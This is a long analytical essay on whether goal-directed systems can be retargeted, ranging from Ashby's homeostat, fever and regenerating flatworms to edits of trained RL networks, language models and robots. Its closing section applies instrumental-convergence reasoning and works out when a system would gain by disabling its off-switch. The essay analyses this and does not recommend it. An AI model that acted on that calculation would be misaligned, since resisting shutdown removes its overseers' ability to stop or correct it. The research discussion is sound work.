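Each of the homeostat's four units has a pivoted magnet whose angle from the centre must stay within limits. Each unit sends the other three a current roughly proportional to this angle, which pushes on their magnets. Each connection has a strength and a polarity, which determines the direction of the push. Depending on the combination of these values, the pushes either cancel any small displacement and return the magnets to the centre, or amplify it until the magnets swing away.

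Each unit also has a stepping switch with 25 positions. Each position gives the unit's incoming connections a different set of values, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. When a unit's magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and the switch moves from one position to the next until the magnet is back within that limit. The four switches have 25⁴ = 390,625 possible combinations of positions.

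The simplest test used one unit, with its output connected back to its own magnet. The operator pushed the magnet aside, and it returned to the centre without the switch moving. He then reversed the polarity of the connection, so that the current drove the magnet away from the centre. The magnet passed its limit, and the switch moved by one position. The new position happened to make the unit stable again, and the magnet came back. When the operator reversed the polarity a second time, the switch went through three positions that left the unit unstable before a fourth made it stable.

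With three units connected in a ring, the machine could compensate for a fault in one connection by changing another. At first, pushing magnet 1 down made magnet 2 move down, which made magnet 3 move down, and magnet 3 then pushed magnet 1 back up. The operator reversed the effect of magnet 2 on magnet 3, which made the ring unstable. The switch that controlled the connection from 1 to 2 then stepped until it reached a position that reversed this connection too. The two reversals cancelled, so when the operator pushed magnet 1, magnet 3 again pushed it back.

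Ashby also tried a complication he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. He joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so they had to move together. This made the machine unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached settings that kept it stable with the fibre in place. When he lifted the fibre off, the machine became unstable again, because those settings depended on it.

### Changing the means or changing the target

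While the switches are at rest, their positions are parameters that determine how the magnets move. Over a longer run, the positions change as the machine operates, so they are part of the state. This is why Ashby counts eight variables in the whole machine, four angles and four switch positions. The 45° limit stays fixed. Wherever the switches start, the magnets end up near the centre, provided that the search reaches a combination that works. Changing the starting positions affects only how the machine holds its magnets there, so the homeostat is a fixed-target system with respect to its switch positions.

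This verdict depends on how precisely we describe the target. Ashby calls a system "ultrastable" if it discards any setting that takes a variable past its limits and keeps any setting that doesn't. Suppose another such machine has limits of 0 and 5. One setting might hold its variable at 2 and another at 4, and the machine would keep whichever it found first. The two settings have the same target if we count the whole range from 0 to 5 as the target, but different targets if we count the exact value where the variable settles.

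Moving the limits changes the target. In one of Ashby's examples, the limits move from 0 and 5 to 15 and 20, and the system keeps changing its settings until it finds one that holds the variable between 15 and 20. In the homeostat, an engineer could change the limit by fitting a relay that closes at a different current. The machine can't do this itself, since no switch position affects the relay.

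Ashby thinks an animal's genes specify the limits, so natural selection can change these limits over many generations. The limit that triggers a change of behaviour has to be narrower than the limit of survival. A kitten that tried something new only when its skin reached a fatal temperature would die before it could learn.

Changing what the system senses can also move its target. Suppose an ultrastable system keeps an incoming signal between 0 and 10, and the signal equals 5a − 20, where a is some quantity in its surroundings. The system will then keep a between 4 and 6. If someone changes the signal to 5a + 5, the same system, with the same limits on the signal, will keep a between −1 and 1. The faulty sensor moved the thermostat's target in the same way.

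Training can change how a homeostat reaches its target without changing the target. Ashby demonstrated this with three units, acting as the trainer himself. Whenever a push on magnet 1 made magnet 2 move in the same direction, he forced magnet 3 past its limit. He had to do this twice, and each time the switches stepped to new settings. On the third test magnet 2 moved in the opposite direction, and it did so again on the next two. The machine's limits were the same as before, and without the trainer it would have kept a stable setting in which the two magnets moved together. Someone who watched only those magnets might still conclude that the machine had acquired the goal of moving them in opposite directions.

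Ashby saw the same kind of compensation in surgical experiments on animals. Roger Sperry cut the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm, and rejoined them the wrong way round. The monkey's movements were badly uncoordinated at first but became essentially normal. The homeostat would explain this if departures from normal movement excited the brain enough to make it change its connections. Ashby has to assume that they do, so the recovery fits his theory but doesn't show that a monkey's brain works like his machine.

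### Fever as a change of target

A chemical change inside an animal can also alter what it pursues. Ashby gives the example of sex hormones, and points out that a very simple parameter may produce complicated behaviour. A hormone that is either present or absent could switch a mammal between two elaborate patterns of behaviour, because the complexity comes from the nervous system the hormone acts on.

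Fever provides more direct evidence of a moved target, because we can compare the animal's temperature with its efforts to change it. A healthy mammal shivers when it is too cold. *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology* (Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues, 2025) points out that a mammal with a fever may shiver or look for a warmer place when its body is already hotter than normal. The traditional explanation is that the brain stores a set point for body temperature, like the setting on a thermostat, and that fever raises it.

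A high body temperature does not by itself show that the target has moved. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* (Imeri, 2017) compares a patient whose fever is rising with a marathon runner. The patient shivers under a blanket because their temperature is still below its new target, so the body produces and conserves heat. The runner sweats heavily because exercise has pushed their temperature above an unchanged target faster than sweating can bring it down.

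### A stable temperature without a stored one

In *Thermoregulation*, Romanovsky (2006) argues that the brain has no single controller for body temperature and doesn't compare the temperature with a stored value. Shivering, sweating and the narrowing of blood vessels in the skin each have their own nerve loop, which responds to its own combination of skin and internal temperatures. The loops work together because each changes the body temperature that the others respond to. Romanovsky calls the resulting temperature a balance point, because "set point" suggests a unified control system.

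Nerve recordings fit this account. Cooling the skin activated the nerves to blood vessels in the tail and back skin, to heat-producing brown fat and to the hind-limb muscles, but these nerves had quite different temperature thresholds. Imeri adds that a central controller isn't needed to explain why the body narrows its blood vessels before it shivers. If the loop that uses less energy has a threshold closer to normal body temperature, it will start first.

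For example, with invented numbers, suppose a body's resting metabolism would warm it by 1 degree per hour if no heat escaped. A cooling loop removes 2 degrees per hour for every degree the body is above 36.5 °C, and a heating loop adds 2 degrees per hour for every degree it is below 36 °C. If heat escapes only through the cooling loop, the body settles at 37 °C, where that loop removes the 1 degree per hour that metabolism adds.

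| Change | Body settles at | Heating loop once settled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 °C | off |
| Both thresholds 2 degrees higher | 39 °C | off |
| Only the cooling threshold 2 degrees higher | 39 °C | off |
| Only the heating threshold 2 degrees higher | 37.5 °C | on |
| Cooling loop twice as strong | 36.75 °C | off |
| Five times as much metabolic heat | 39 °C | off |

Neither loop contains the number 37. If both thresholds rise by 2 degrees, a body at 37 °C starts to shiver, because the heating loop now turns on below 38 °C. Shivering stops at 38 °C, and metabolism then warms the body to 39 °C. Raising only the cooling threshold also brings the body to 39 °C, but more slowly and without shivering. A patient's shivering is therefore evidence that the heating threshold has risen too.

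The last row corresponds to the runner, whose cooling loop removes 5 degrees per hour. When the run ends, the runner's body cools to 37 °C. The body with a fever is also at 39 °C, but its cooling loop removes only 1 degree per hour, and the body stays at that temperature until the thresholds fall.

In this model, no single number sets the balance point the way a dial sets a thermostat. The balance point depends on two thresholds, the strengths of the loops and how much heat the body produces. Strengthening the cooling loop therefore moves it, whereas installing a stronger heater usually doesn't change the temperature of a room with a thermostat.

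Imeri explains that, on the multiple-loop account, fever moves the balance point by shifting the thresholds of several loops. This would count as changing one parameter if a single chemical signal raised all the thresholds, since the parameter would be the signal's strength. If separate processes raised each threshold, fever would be several changes that happen together. Flint's definition of a target doesn't require a stored value, so by that definition fever moves the target in either case. The dispute is about how many things someone would have to change to move the target on purpose.

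Mitchell and colleagues take a position between the two accounts. They keep "set point" for the threshold of each separate response, but reject a single set point for the whole body. They also argue that the system balances heat gain and heat loss rather than bringing the body to a particular temperature. The body may therefore settle at a somewhat different temperature in a hotter or colder environment without any change in its thresholds. *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat* (2020) still takes the older view, describing a thermostat in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, with a set point for internal temperature.

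Fever may also be a change of means if we take the animal's broader target to be survival. Mitchell and colleagues mention that a high, stable body temperature may make animals less susceptible to pathogens. If a fever helps an animal survive an infection, the new temperature target is a means to survival, just as the controller in the earlier example adjusted the thermostat's dial to reach its own target. The animal's survival still depends on the same wider set of limits as before.

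### Two-headed flatworms

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a thin slice. A piece without a head or tail normally grows one of each in the usual places. Experiments from the laboratory of the developmental biologist Michael Levin suggest that a brief treatment can change the body that a piece grows into.

*Looking for keys in model organisms* (Rorot, 2026) describes the main experiment, by Oviedo and colleagues. They cut off the worms' tails along with part of the body, and briefly put the worms in water containing octanol. This chemical blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals. The worms then regenerated in plain water. The experimenters also cut some worms' nerve cords, which run along the body, because signals from an existing head can suppress the growth of another.

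Many of the treated worms grew a second head, and some grew a third. The extra head replaced the tail or stuck out from the side. When the experimenters cut two-headed worms again in plain water, the worms grew back with two heads, and *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* (2016) reports that this continued long after the octanol had left their tissues. Later experiments by Durant and colleagues, also from Levin's laboratory, confirmed the result. This makes a chance result less likely, but a replication by a group with different methods and expectations would be stronger evidence.

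The persistence matters more than the second head. The worms returned to the two-headed body after injury. If they had gone back to growing one head, octanol would only have disturbed a single regeneration. The new body also functioned reasonably well. *Does regeneration recapitulate phylogeny?* (2020) notes that two-headed and four-headed worms kept a pharynx, the tube through which they feed, and that it apparently worked.

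Levin thinks the pattern of electrical signals between cells stores at least part of the body plan. *Counting with Cilia* (2022) summarizes his view of regeneration as a process that reduces the difference between the present body and the target body, much as a thermostat does with temperature. If he is right, octanol changed the stored plan, and the cells built the new body with the same machinery as before. The experimenters would then have retargeted the worm without editing its DNA, whereas retargeting Flint's tree would require new DNA in every cell.

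The octanol treatment is a small change in that it is brief and easy to describe, but it reaches cells throughout the animal, so it isn't microscopic in Flint's sense. Octanol only interrupts communication between cells. It contains no description of a second head, whereas new coordinates specify the vase robot's destination.

A more cautious explanation of the results doesn't require a stored plan. A planarian may have two stable forms, one with a head and a tail and one with two heads, much as the ball had two wells. Octanol could push the regenerating tissue from one form to the other, and the tissue would stay there after the chemical had gone. The tissue would then have changed state within a system that had both forms as targets all along.

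Related findings fit this explanation well. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015) reports that experimenters cut the heads off another species of planarian and briefly treated the worms with octanol. Some of the worms grew heads shaped like those of three other species, although their genes were unchanged. Chance determined which shape each worm grew, so the experimenters weren't choosing a target the way someone sets a temperature on a dial.

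Other treatments can also produce two heads. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* lists ivermectin, which opens channels for chloride, and several drugs that interfere with chemical signals between nerve cells. Silencing the gene for β-catenin, a protein in the signalling system that sets the head-to-tail axis, can produce more than two heads. *Does regeneration recapitulate phylogeny?* describes worms that, up to four weeks after this treatment, had heads all the way round and a disorganized or missing pharynx. If such different disturbances lead to extra heads, the worm may have only a few available forms, and a disturbance may simply help determine which one it takes.

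This doesn't rule out Levin's reading. Different drugs might all alter the same electrical pattern, and a stored plan might be hard to edit precisely with crude tools. Rorot still considers the inference from electrical activity to stored information provisional, because researchers haven't yet worked out in detail which electrical states correspond to which information. He also warns that attributing a function to one structure can hide the contribution of others that are always present. In the worm, the genes and chemical signals that set the head-to-tail axis are obvious candidates for such overlooked contributors.

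On both readings, a piece of a two-headed worm differs from a piece of an ordinary worm in something other than its genes, but the readings differ on whether this is a difference in a parameter. If an electrical pattern stayed fixed while the tissue grew, it would be a parameter during that regeneration. Over the worm's whole life it would be part of the state, since a treatment can change it. The homeostat's switch positions are likewise a parameter over a short period and part of the state over a longer one. But changing them leaves the magnets' target at the centre, whereas the change in the worm makes later regenerations produce a different body.

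Levin's reading would gain support if experimenters could choose a body in advance, produce the electrical pattern for it and reliably obtain that body, even when random disturbances don't produce that form. The worm would then resemble the vase robot. If experimenters could obtain only a few forms, the worm would have more than one target but would be closer to the ball on the surface with two wells.

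## Can a trained AI system with one goal be retargeted?

Suppose engineers train a game-playing network twice, once with a reward for collecting keys and once with a reward for collecting swords. They may get one player that always goes for a key and another that always goes for a sword. The engineers can determine which player they get through the reward function, but neither trained player has a setting that would make it go for the other item.

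Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy, the finished rule that maps observations to actions. A retargetable process can therefore produce policies that each have a single fixed target.

A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, change roles much as the homeostat's switch positions did. During training, the weights are the state and the reward function is a parameter. After training, the weights are fixed and become parameters of the policy. The reward function usually has no further effect, because the policy takes only observations as input.

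Chance also affects training, so the same reward function can produce different policies. Suppose that, with one reward function, seven out of ten training runs produce a player that always leaves the first room of a game, and the other three produce one that always stays. The probability that training produces a player that leaves is then 0.7, although each player does the same thing every time. The theorem compares these probabilities across the reward functions that developers might have used. For a finished policy, the count describes the other policies that developers could have made instead.

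The count doesn't depend on a trained policy pursuing reward. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that reward changes the network during training but doesn't ensure that the policy will pursue reward in situations unlike those it was trained in.

### How much must a training process explore?

In Montezuma's Revenge, rewarding items can't get DQN to leave the first room, but an algorithm that explores three more rooms meets the theorem's condition. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores the game far better, to be even more retargetable because it can discover more of the possible final inventories and remember how to reach them.

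They also consider a reward of 1 for the opening screen and 0 for everything else. Any reasonable algorithm will train a player to stay on that screen. If someone swaps the rewards for the opening and final screens, only an algorithm that explores very well will train a player to finish the game.

Extending this example with invented numbers shows how much exploration the theorem requires. Suppose a player can end on any of 1,000 screens, 10 in the first room and 990 outside it. The reward function gives 1 to a single screen and 0 to the rest, so its orbit has 1,000 members. If training never finds the rewarded screen, the player stays in the first room.

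| Outside screens that training can find | Reward functions that make the player leave | Reward functions that make it stay | Retargetable from staying to leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | no |
| 100 | 100 | 900 | no |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | yes, with a factor of 1 |
| 990 | 990 | 10 | yes, with a factor of 99 |

In the second row, developers can already send the player to any of 100 places outside the room, so the process is retargetable in the ordinary sense. But the formal condition fails, because no permutation can turn 900 reward functions into 100 different ones. Better exploration makes the condition hold only once at least half of the orbit leads out of the room.

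Turner and Tadepalli's arguments about the game differ a good deal in strength, as the next table shows.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| An n-fold retargetable procedure favours B over A by a factor of n | proof |
| A player that picks the final screen with the highest reward usually leaves the first room | informal argument, with a proof in an appendix |
| Item rewards can't retarget DQN out of the first room | DQN's poor exploration of the game |
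| Item rewards can retarget an algorithm that explores four rooms | argument that assumes the algorithm knows how to get the items |
| Go-Explore is more retargetable than DQN | expectation based on how well it explores |
| More impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable | speculation |
| Different reward functions give trained agents different internal goals | speculation, by analogy with changing a person's reward circuitry |

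Their prediction about real systems depends on the last row. If different rewards produce different internal goals, they expect advanced reinforcement learning to train power-seeking policies for most reward functions. Without that assumption, the proofs still hold for the procedures they cover, which don't include training a large network on a complicated task.

### Training without a reward function

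Imitation learning is Turner's example of a process that no utility function can retarget, because it uses demonstrations instead. If the demonstrations are recordings of someone playing Montezuma's Revenge, training adjusts the network's weights until its moves match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The theorem is harder to apply to recordings than to rewards. Swapping two rewards always gives another possible reward function, but swapping a key for a sword in a recording may produce one in which the player picks up a sword in a room that has none. Such a recording would not be in the set of parameters under consideration, and the theorem requires every permuted parameter to be in that set.

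Large language models are first trained to predict human text, which is a form of imitation. Developers usually add reinforcement learning afterwards. A new reward function can change the result of that later stage, but changing the result of the earlier stage requires different text.

### When several goals fit the same rewards

A fixed reward function may not determine which goal a trained agent learns. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the training-compatible goal set as all goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals, and argue that incentives to seek power are still likely under some simplifying assumptions.

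Suppose a network learns to solve mazes whose cheese is always in the top-right corner. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" earn the same reward, so both belong to the set of goals that fit the training reward function. The relevant count is now the number of goals in that set, whereas Turner and Tadepalli count reward functions. The set excludes any goal that would have led to bad results in training, no matter how many permutations of the reward function would have favoured it.

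### Retargeting the search

Developers who find that a network has learned the wrong goal can train it again. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed changing the goal inside the network instead, which he calls retargeting the search. He assumes that the network has an internal concept of what its developers want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends". He also assumes that it contains a general-purpose search process, which can take many different goals and work out how to achieve each one.

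With good enough tools for examining networks, engineers would find the concept and the search process, and then make the concept the search's goal. This is like writing new coordinates into the vase robot's memory. It would no longer matter which of the goals compatible with its training the network had learned, because the engineers would overwrite the learned goal.

Engineers would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. He also thinks engineers would probably have to retarget a network repeatedly during training, while its search process was only partly formed, to keep it from becoming dangerous before they finished.

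Several commenters doubted that trained networks would contain a search process of this kind. One pointed out that a network limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is in generating them. If training has shaped that work around the old goal, changing the goal used in the final comparison may have little effect.

The discussion used A* search as a test case. This algorithm finds a route by first exploring the squares with the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance remaining. Suppose it starts in the middle of a corridor that ends ten squares away in each direction, and someone moves the destination from the left end to the right end without updating the estimates. The algorithm first explores all ten squares on the left, because the old estimates give them lower totals. It then explores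 the ten on the right and succeeds after twice as much work as necessary. In a large maze, misleading estimates could waste far more effort.

Wentworth replied that a program can generate its estimates automatically for any destination. In a maze, for example, it can use the straight-line distance between two points, ignoring the walls, wherever the destination is. With such estimates, changing the destination in the corridor would send the algorithm straight to the right.

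Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialized rules for judging who is likely to win. If someone gave it a goal about its number of pawns instead, the search would still run, but those rules and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. By Flint's standard this wouldn't count as retargeting, since the program would pursue the new goal much less effectively than the old one. Someone would also have to build new rules, perhaps by training them separately.

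Wentworth accepts that many tasks favour specialized methods, but he expects the most dangerous systems to be general ones, which have to handle many goals. He compares them to people, such as one who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, and at other times moderated online debates and shipped books abroad by Christmas. This argument supports the existence of retargetable search in systems that already handle many goals, but it gives less reason to expect it in a network that has only ever had one goal.

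### Editing a maze-solver

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reported an early attempt to change a trained network's target by modifying its internals. The study used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 area. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Three distances measured in each maze predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. Both goals were present after training, and the layout of the maze influenced which one the network pursued.

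Mini and colleagues then looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes from each observation. About halfway through the network, these form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that corresponds to the maze. In 11 of the channels, the activations were high where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the activations in them with ones recorded in other mazes. They did this in 200 mazes and checked whether the most likely move changed at the point where the routes to the two goals diverged. It changed in 40% of the mazes when the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when they came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

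They could also choose a destination by hand. Setting one activation in one channel to a high value often made the network go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This changed one of 32,768 activations and none of the weights.

The retargeting was only partial. Mini and colleagues measured it by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to the chosen square. Averaged over all the squares of 13×13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures aren't success rates. If every move on a ten-step route has a probability of 0.647, the network follows the whole route without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% at 0.695. (It may still arrive by a detour.)

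Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. The edit apparently changed where the network treated the cheese as being, without removing its tendency to go to the corner. The thermostat's faulty sensor similarly changed the room's temperature by changing the reading.

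### Changing a plan without changing its goal

Later work gained more precise control over a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares in an 8×8 grid. Planning ahead helps because one misplaced box can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network that had no built-in model of the game. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. For each square, the probes could predict the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it.

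Together, these predictions formed a plan. When the researchers made the player wait five steps before its first move, the plan improved during the wait. The network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked, or changed which marked square it would push a box to. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found related structure in the same kind of network, where many channels directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction.

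To check that the plan affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a longer one. They edited the activations so that the plan avoided the short route and began along the longer one. They edited the player's planned path in one set of levels and a box's planned path in the other. Each set contained 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An edit counted as successful only if the player solved the level by the longer route. As a baseline, they made edits of similar size using random probes.

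| Edited layer | Player takes the longer path | With random probes | Box takes the longer path | With random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The baseline results varied widely between random probes, but the trained probes did better in every comparison. At every step, the researchers repeated the part of the edit that blocked the short route, so the success rates are for a plan maintained by repeated intervention.

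These rates are much higher than anyone could infer from the maze experiment, but the edits changed only the network's route to its target. In every successful run, the boxes still ended up on the marked squares. The edits altered the network's plan, which is part of its state, like a homeostat's switch positions. To show that the Sokoban player was retargetable, someone would have to make it pursue a different arrangement of boxes just as reliably.

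*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025), a preliminary study, looked for a changeable goal in a network that plays a more open-ended game. The network has about 5 million weights and plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft that rewards many different achievements, such as gathering wood, making tools and killing monsters. Probes of the network's activations could predict which achievement or item would come next, but equally simple classifiers did about as well using only the raw observations. Using the probes to edit the activations didn't make the player pursue other goals.

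Editing the weights worked much better. The experimenter trained copies of the network further, rewarding each for a single task, such as killing cows or placing stone on water, and then transferred the weights that had changed most back into the original network. Transferring 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy at the new task. Transferring the weights for two tasks at once generally made the player pursue both.

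This change gives the network a new target by altering only a few of its parts. But the experimenter found the weights by training the network again for 50 million steps on the new reward. The result shows that the training process is retargetable and that its effect on the weights is concentrated in a few places. It doesn't provide a way to set an arbitrary goal directly. The write-up's interpretation is that the copied weights are reflexes tied to particular goals, not a planning process that someone could redirect, although it describes the results as inconclusive.

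### Editing language models and robots

Researchers have moved a short-term goal from one context to another in a language model. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of two to four programming tasks, such as checking whether a list contains any palindromes. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. The researchers identified 122 heads whose outputs represented the task the model was about to carry out.

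Descriptions decoded from these heads matched the upcoming task about 60% of the time at the end of the line before the new code, and more than 90% of the time by the indentation of the next line. Sen Sharma and colleagues then copied the heads' outputs from a Python context into a C++ one. The model carried out the original task in C++ in up to 96% of cases, although the code used different words and symbols. Another language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches, so the figure doesn't mean 96% of the programs were correct.

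The task is also stored redundantly. When the researchers prevented the 122 heads from reading the instructions, the model still did most of the tasks, but it failed much more often when they did the same to 250 heads. Similarly, changing the destination of the vase robot with several copies of its coordinates required changing most of the copies.

Other attempts to edit language models have failed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also from 2026, reports an experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The experimenters moved either the agent or the goal, recorded the model's activations, and copied them one layer at a time into a run where neither had moved. The model's next action never changed in 456 attempts, even though the move had made a different action the best one. A single layer may hold too little of the information,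 as in the coding model, where the relevant heads were spread across many layers.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that being able to decode a model's activations means being able to control the model. Activations from the end of a model's reasoning predicted how strongly it favoured one next action over the others, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But the experimenters couldn't reliably use those activations to make the model take an action they chose. They tested only single actions, which are in some ways easier to change than lasting goals because the change doesn't have to last through later steps.

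Each movement a robot makes changes what it sees next, which adds to the difficulty of retargeting it. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) studied a network that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. In one set of tests, the experimenters tried to redirect the robot to another task by editing the network's activations with vectors based on their average for each task. The robot did not achieve the other task in any of those runs.

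### Agents that take a goal as input

Unlike the maze and Sokoban networks, the coding model and the robot take a goal as part of their input. Changing a coding model's instructions is enough to make it check for palindromes instead of duplicate letters, without editing its activations. Such a policy is retargetable in the plain sense with respect to its instructions, provided it carries out the new task as well as the old one.

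Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the coding model keeps to its current task by repeatedly reading the instructions and comparing them with the code it has written. They made the model switch to another task halfway through by controlling what the relevant attention heads read from the instructions. If this account is right, the prompt acts as a parameter during a run, and the model keeps deriving its current goal from it.

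They add that models of this size don't reliably persist when they meet an obstacle in the current task. So a model can accept many goals without being much of an optimizing system, in Flint's sense, for any of them.

A system that accepts instructions may also fail to follow some of them. The robot's network learned from ten instructions, none of which contained a negation. In 92 matched cases, adding a negation reduced how often the robot carried out the task by 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a 14-point reduction to a 3-point increase), so the negation may have had no effect. When the experimenters switched instructions partway through a run, the result depended largely on which two tasks were involved.

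Training on fixed goals can have a similar effect in language models. *SteerSearch* (2026) compares two methods of training a model to answer questions by searching for information. Search-R1 trains it on questions that don't change, while SteerSearch trains it to respond to changes. When someone inserted a new question partway through, the model trained with Search-R1 sometimes failed to switch to it, though it could succeed when it had already found the relevant information.

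Like the thermostat, a model that follows instructions can be described as having a single goal, which is to do whatever the instructions ask. A new prompt changes which task the model performs. To make it stop following prompts, someone would normally have to retrain it or edit the network.

### Competence across many goals

An agent that can pursue many goals must know a good deal about its environment, according to a theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues in *General agents contain world models*. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, in which the effects of actions have fixed probabilities. The agent takes as input a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. If the agent performs well enough on all these goals, its choices determine an approximate model of the environment.

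In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible subgoals, and an observer sees which it pursues. For example, suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this gives the agent the goal of making the door open either at most six times in ten presses or more than six times. The agent must commit to one alternative with its first move. An optimal agent chooses "more than six", which has a probability of about 0.65. If the dividing line is seven instead, it chooses "at most seven", which has a probability of about 0.62. Because the agent's choice changes when the dividing line moves from six to seven, the observer can estimate the door's probability at around 0.7 without ever seeing the button pressed.

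A less capable agent may change its choice a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate. If P is the true probability of some effect and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with an optimal agent, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n is 101, and about 0.0075 when n is 10,001. An agent that can achieve longer sequences of subgoals must therefore contain a more accurate model. When n is 1, the expression divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goals all concern only the immediate result of its next action, even optimal choices provide no useful information about the probabilities.

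The argument relies on giving the same agent different goals. The theorem assumes competence on every goal up to a certain length, but the proof uses only n of them. With ten presses, for example, it uses ten goals, one for each possible dividing line. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) reduces the requirement further, to goals built from only two different subgoals. It also covers agents that can't observe the whole environment or that choose partly at random.

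If an agent has only one goal, an observer has no other goals to ask about. An agent that only wants the door open will press the button whether it works 20% of the time or 90%, so the observer can't tell from the press which probability is right. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that such an agent has learned how the button works.

It gives no reason to think the opposite either. The Sokoban network has one task, but Bush and colleagues found that it represents where it will push each box and revises plans that won't work. An agent with one goal may need such knowledge because its circumstances vary. Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models covers an agent that keeps the same utility function but has to adapt to changes in its environment.

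## Does a single target keep a system from seeking resources or resisting shutdown?

Some systems with a single fixed target gather resources, but a ball rolling in a bowl does not. It needs no supplies because gravity moves it to its target and friction stops it there.

By Flint's measure, a tree is hard to retarget, yet it takes in water, nutrients and light and uses them to grow roots and leaves that collect more. It can also sprout a new trunk if someone cuts through the old one, and it does all this without a plan. Flint wrote in 2020 that no machine could gather and use resources as flexibly in as many environments.

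Flint's valley robot is a cleaner test. It makes sure that a ball reaches the bottom of a valley, and if a barrier stops the ball, the robot moves the ball over it. This robot is retargetable because someone could rewrite its program. Suppose the manufacturer builds a second robot with the same program on a chip that nobody can rewrite. The second robot has a fixed target, but it still moves the ball over the barrier, and if the first robot recharges its battery before a long job, so does the second.

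A commenter on Flint's essay imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in one position for as long as possible. Once someone disturbs the position, the AI stops pursuing it. The commenter raised this as a problem for Flint's definition, since an AI that never restores the position has a basin no larger than its target. But resources may still help the AI protect the position. If an unprotected board has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disturbed each day, the position has a 69% chance of lasting a year. In a locked room, where the daily chance is 1 in 10,000, it has a 96% chance. A guard or a backup power supply for the AI might raise this further, and because the goal has no end date, more protection could always help a little. Glue would hold the pieces in the same position without gathering any resources.

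A capable system may also have a goal that gives it little reason to gather resources. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery. An agent whose only goal is to end its own existence, and that can do so immediately, has no reason to protect itself.

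### An argument that considers one goal at a time

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that agents with a wide range of goals would have reason to survive, improve themselves and acquire resources. This claim, instrumental convergence, is about many goals, but the reasoning behind it works for a single goal. Take a target T and a possible first step m, such as charging a battery, and ask whether

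P(T | the system takes m) > P(T | the system does not take m).

If so, and if the system can recognize this and act on it, we have a reason to expect it to take the step.

The same reasoning applies to shutdown. Suppose that in each hour until a system finishes a task, there is a 2% chance that someone switches it off. Disabling the switch takes one hour, always works and has no other downside. The table shows the system's chance of finishing.

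| Task | If it starts at once | If it first disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hours of work, no deadline | 82% | 98% |
| One hour of work, no deadline | 98% | 98% |
| Ten hours of work, due in ten hours | 82% | 0% |

Only the first task gives the system a reason to disable the switch. In the second, disabling it would leave the same one hour of risk and make the system finish later, and in the third it would make the system miss the deadline. A system whose target is to be switched off would have no reason to resist.

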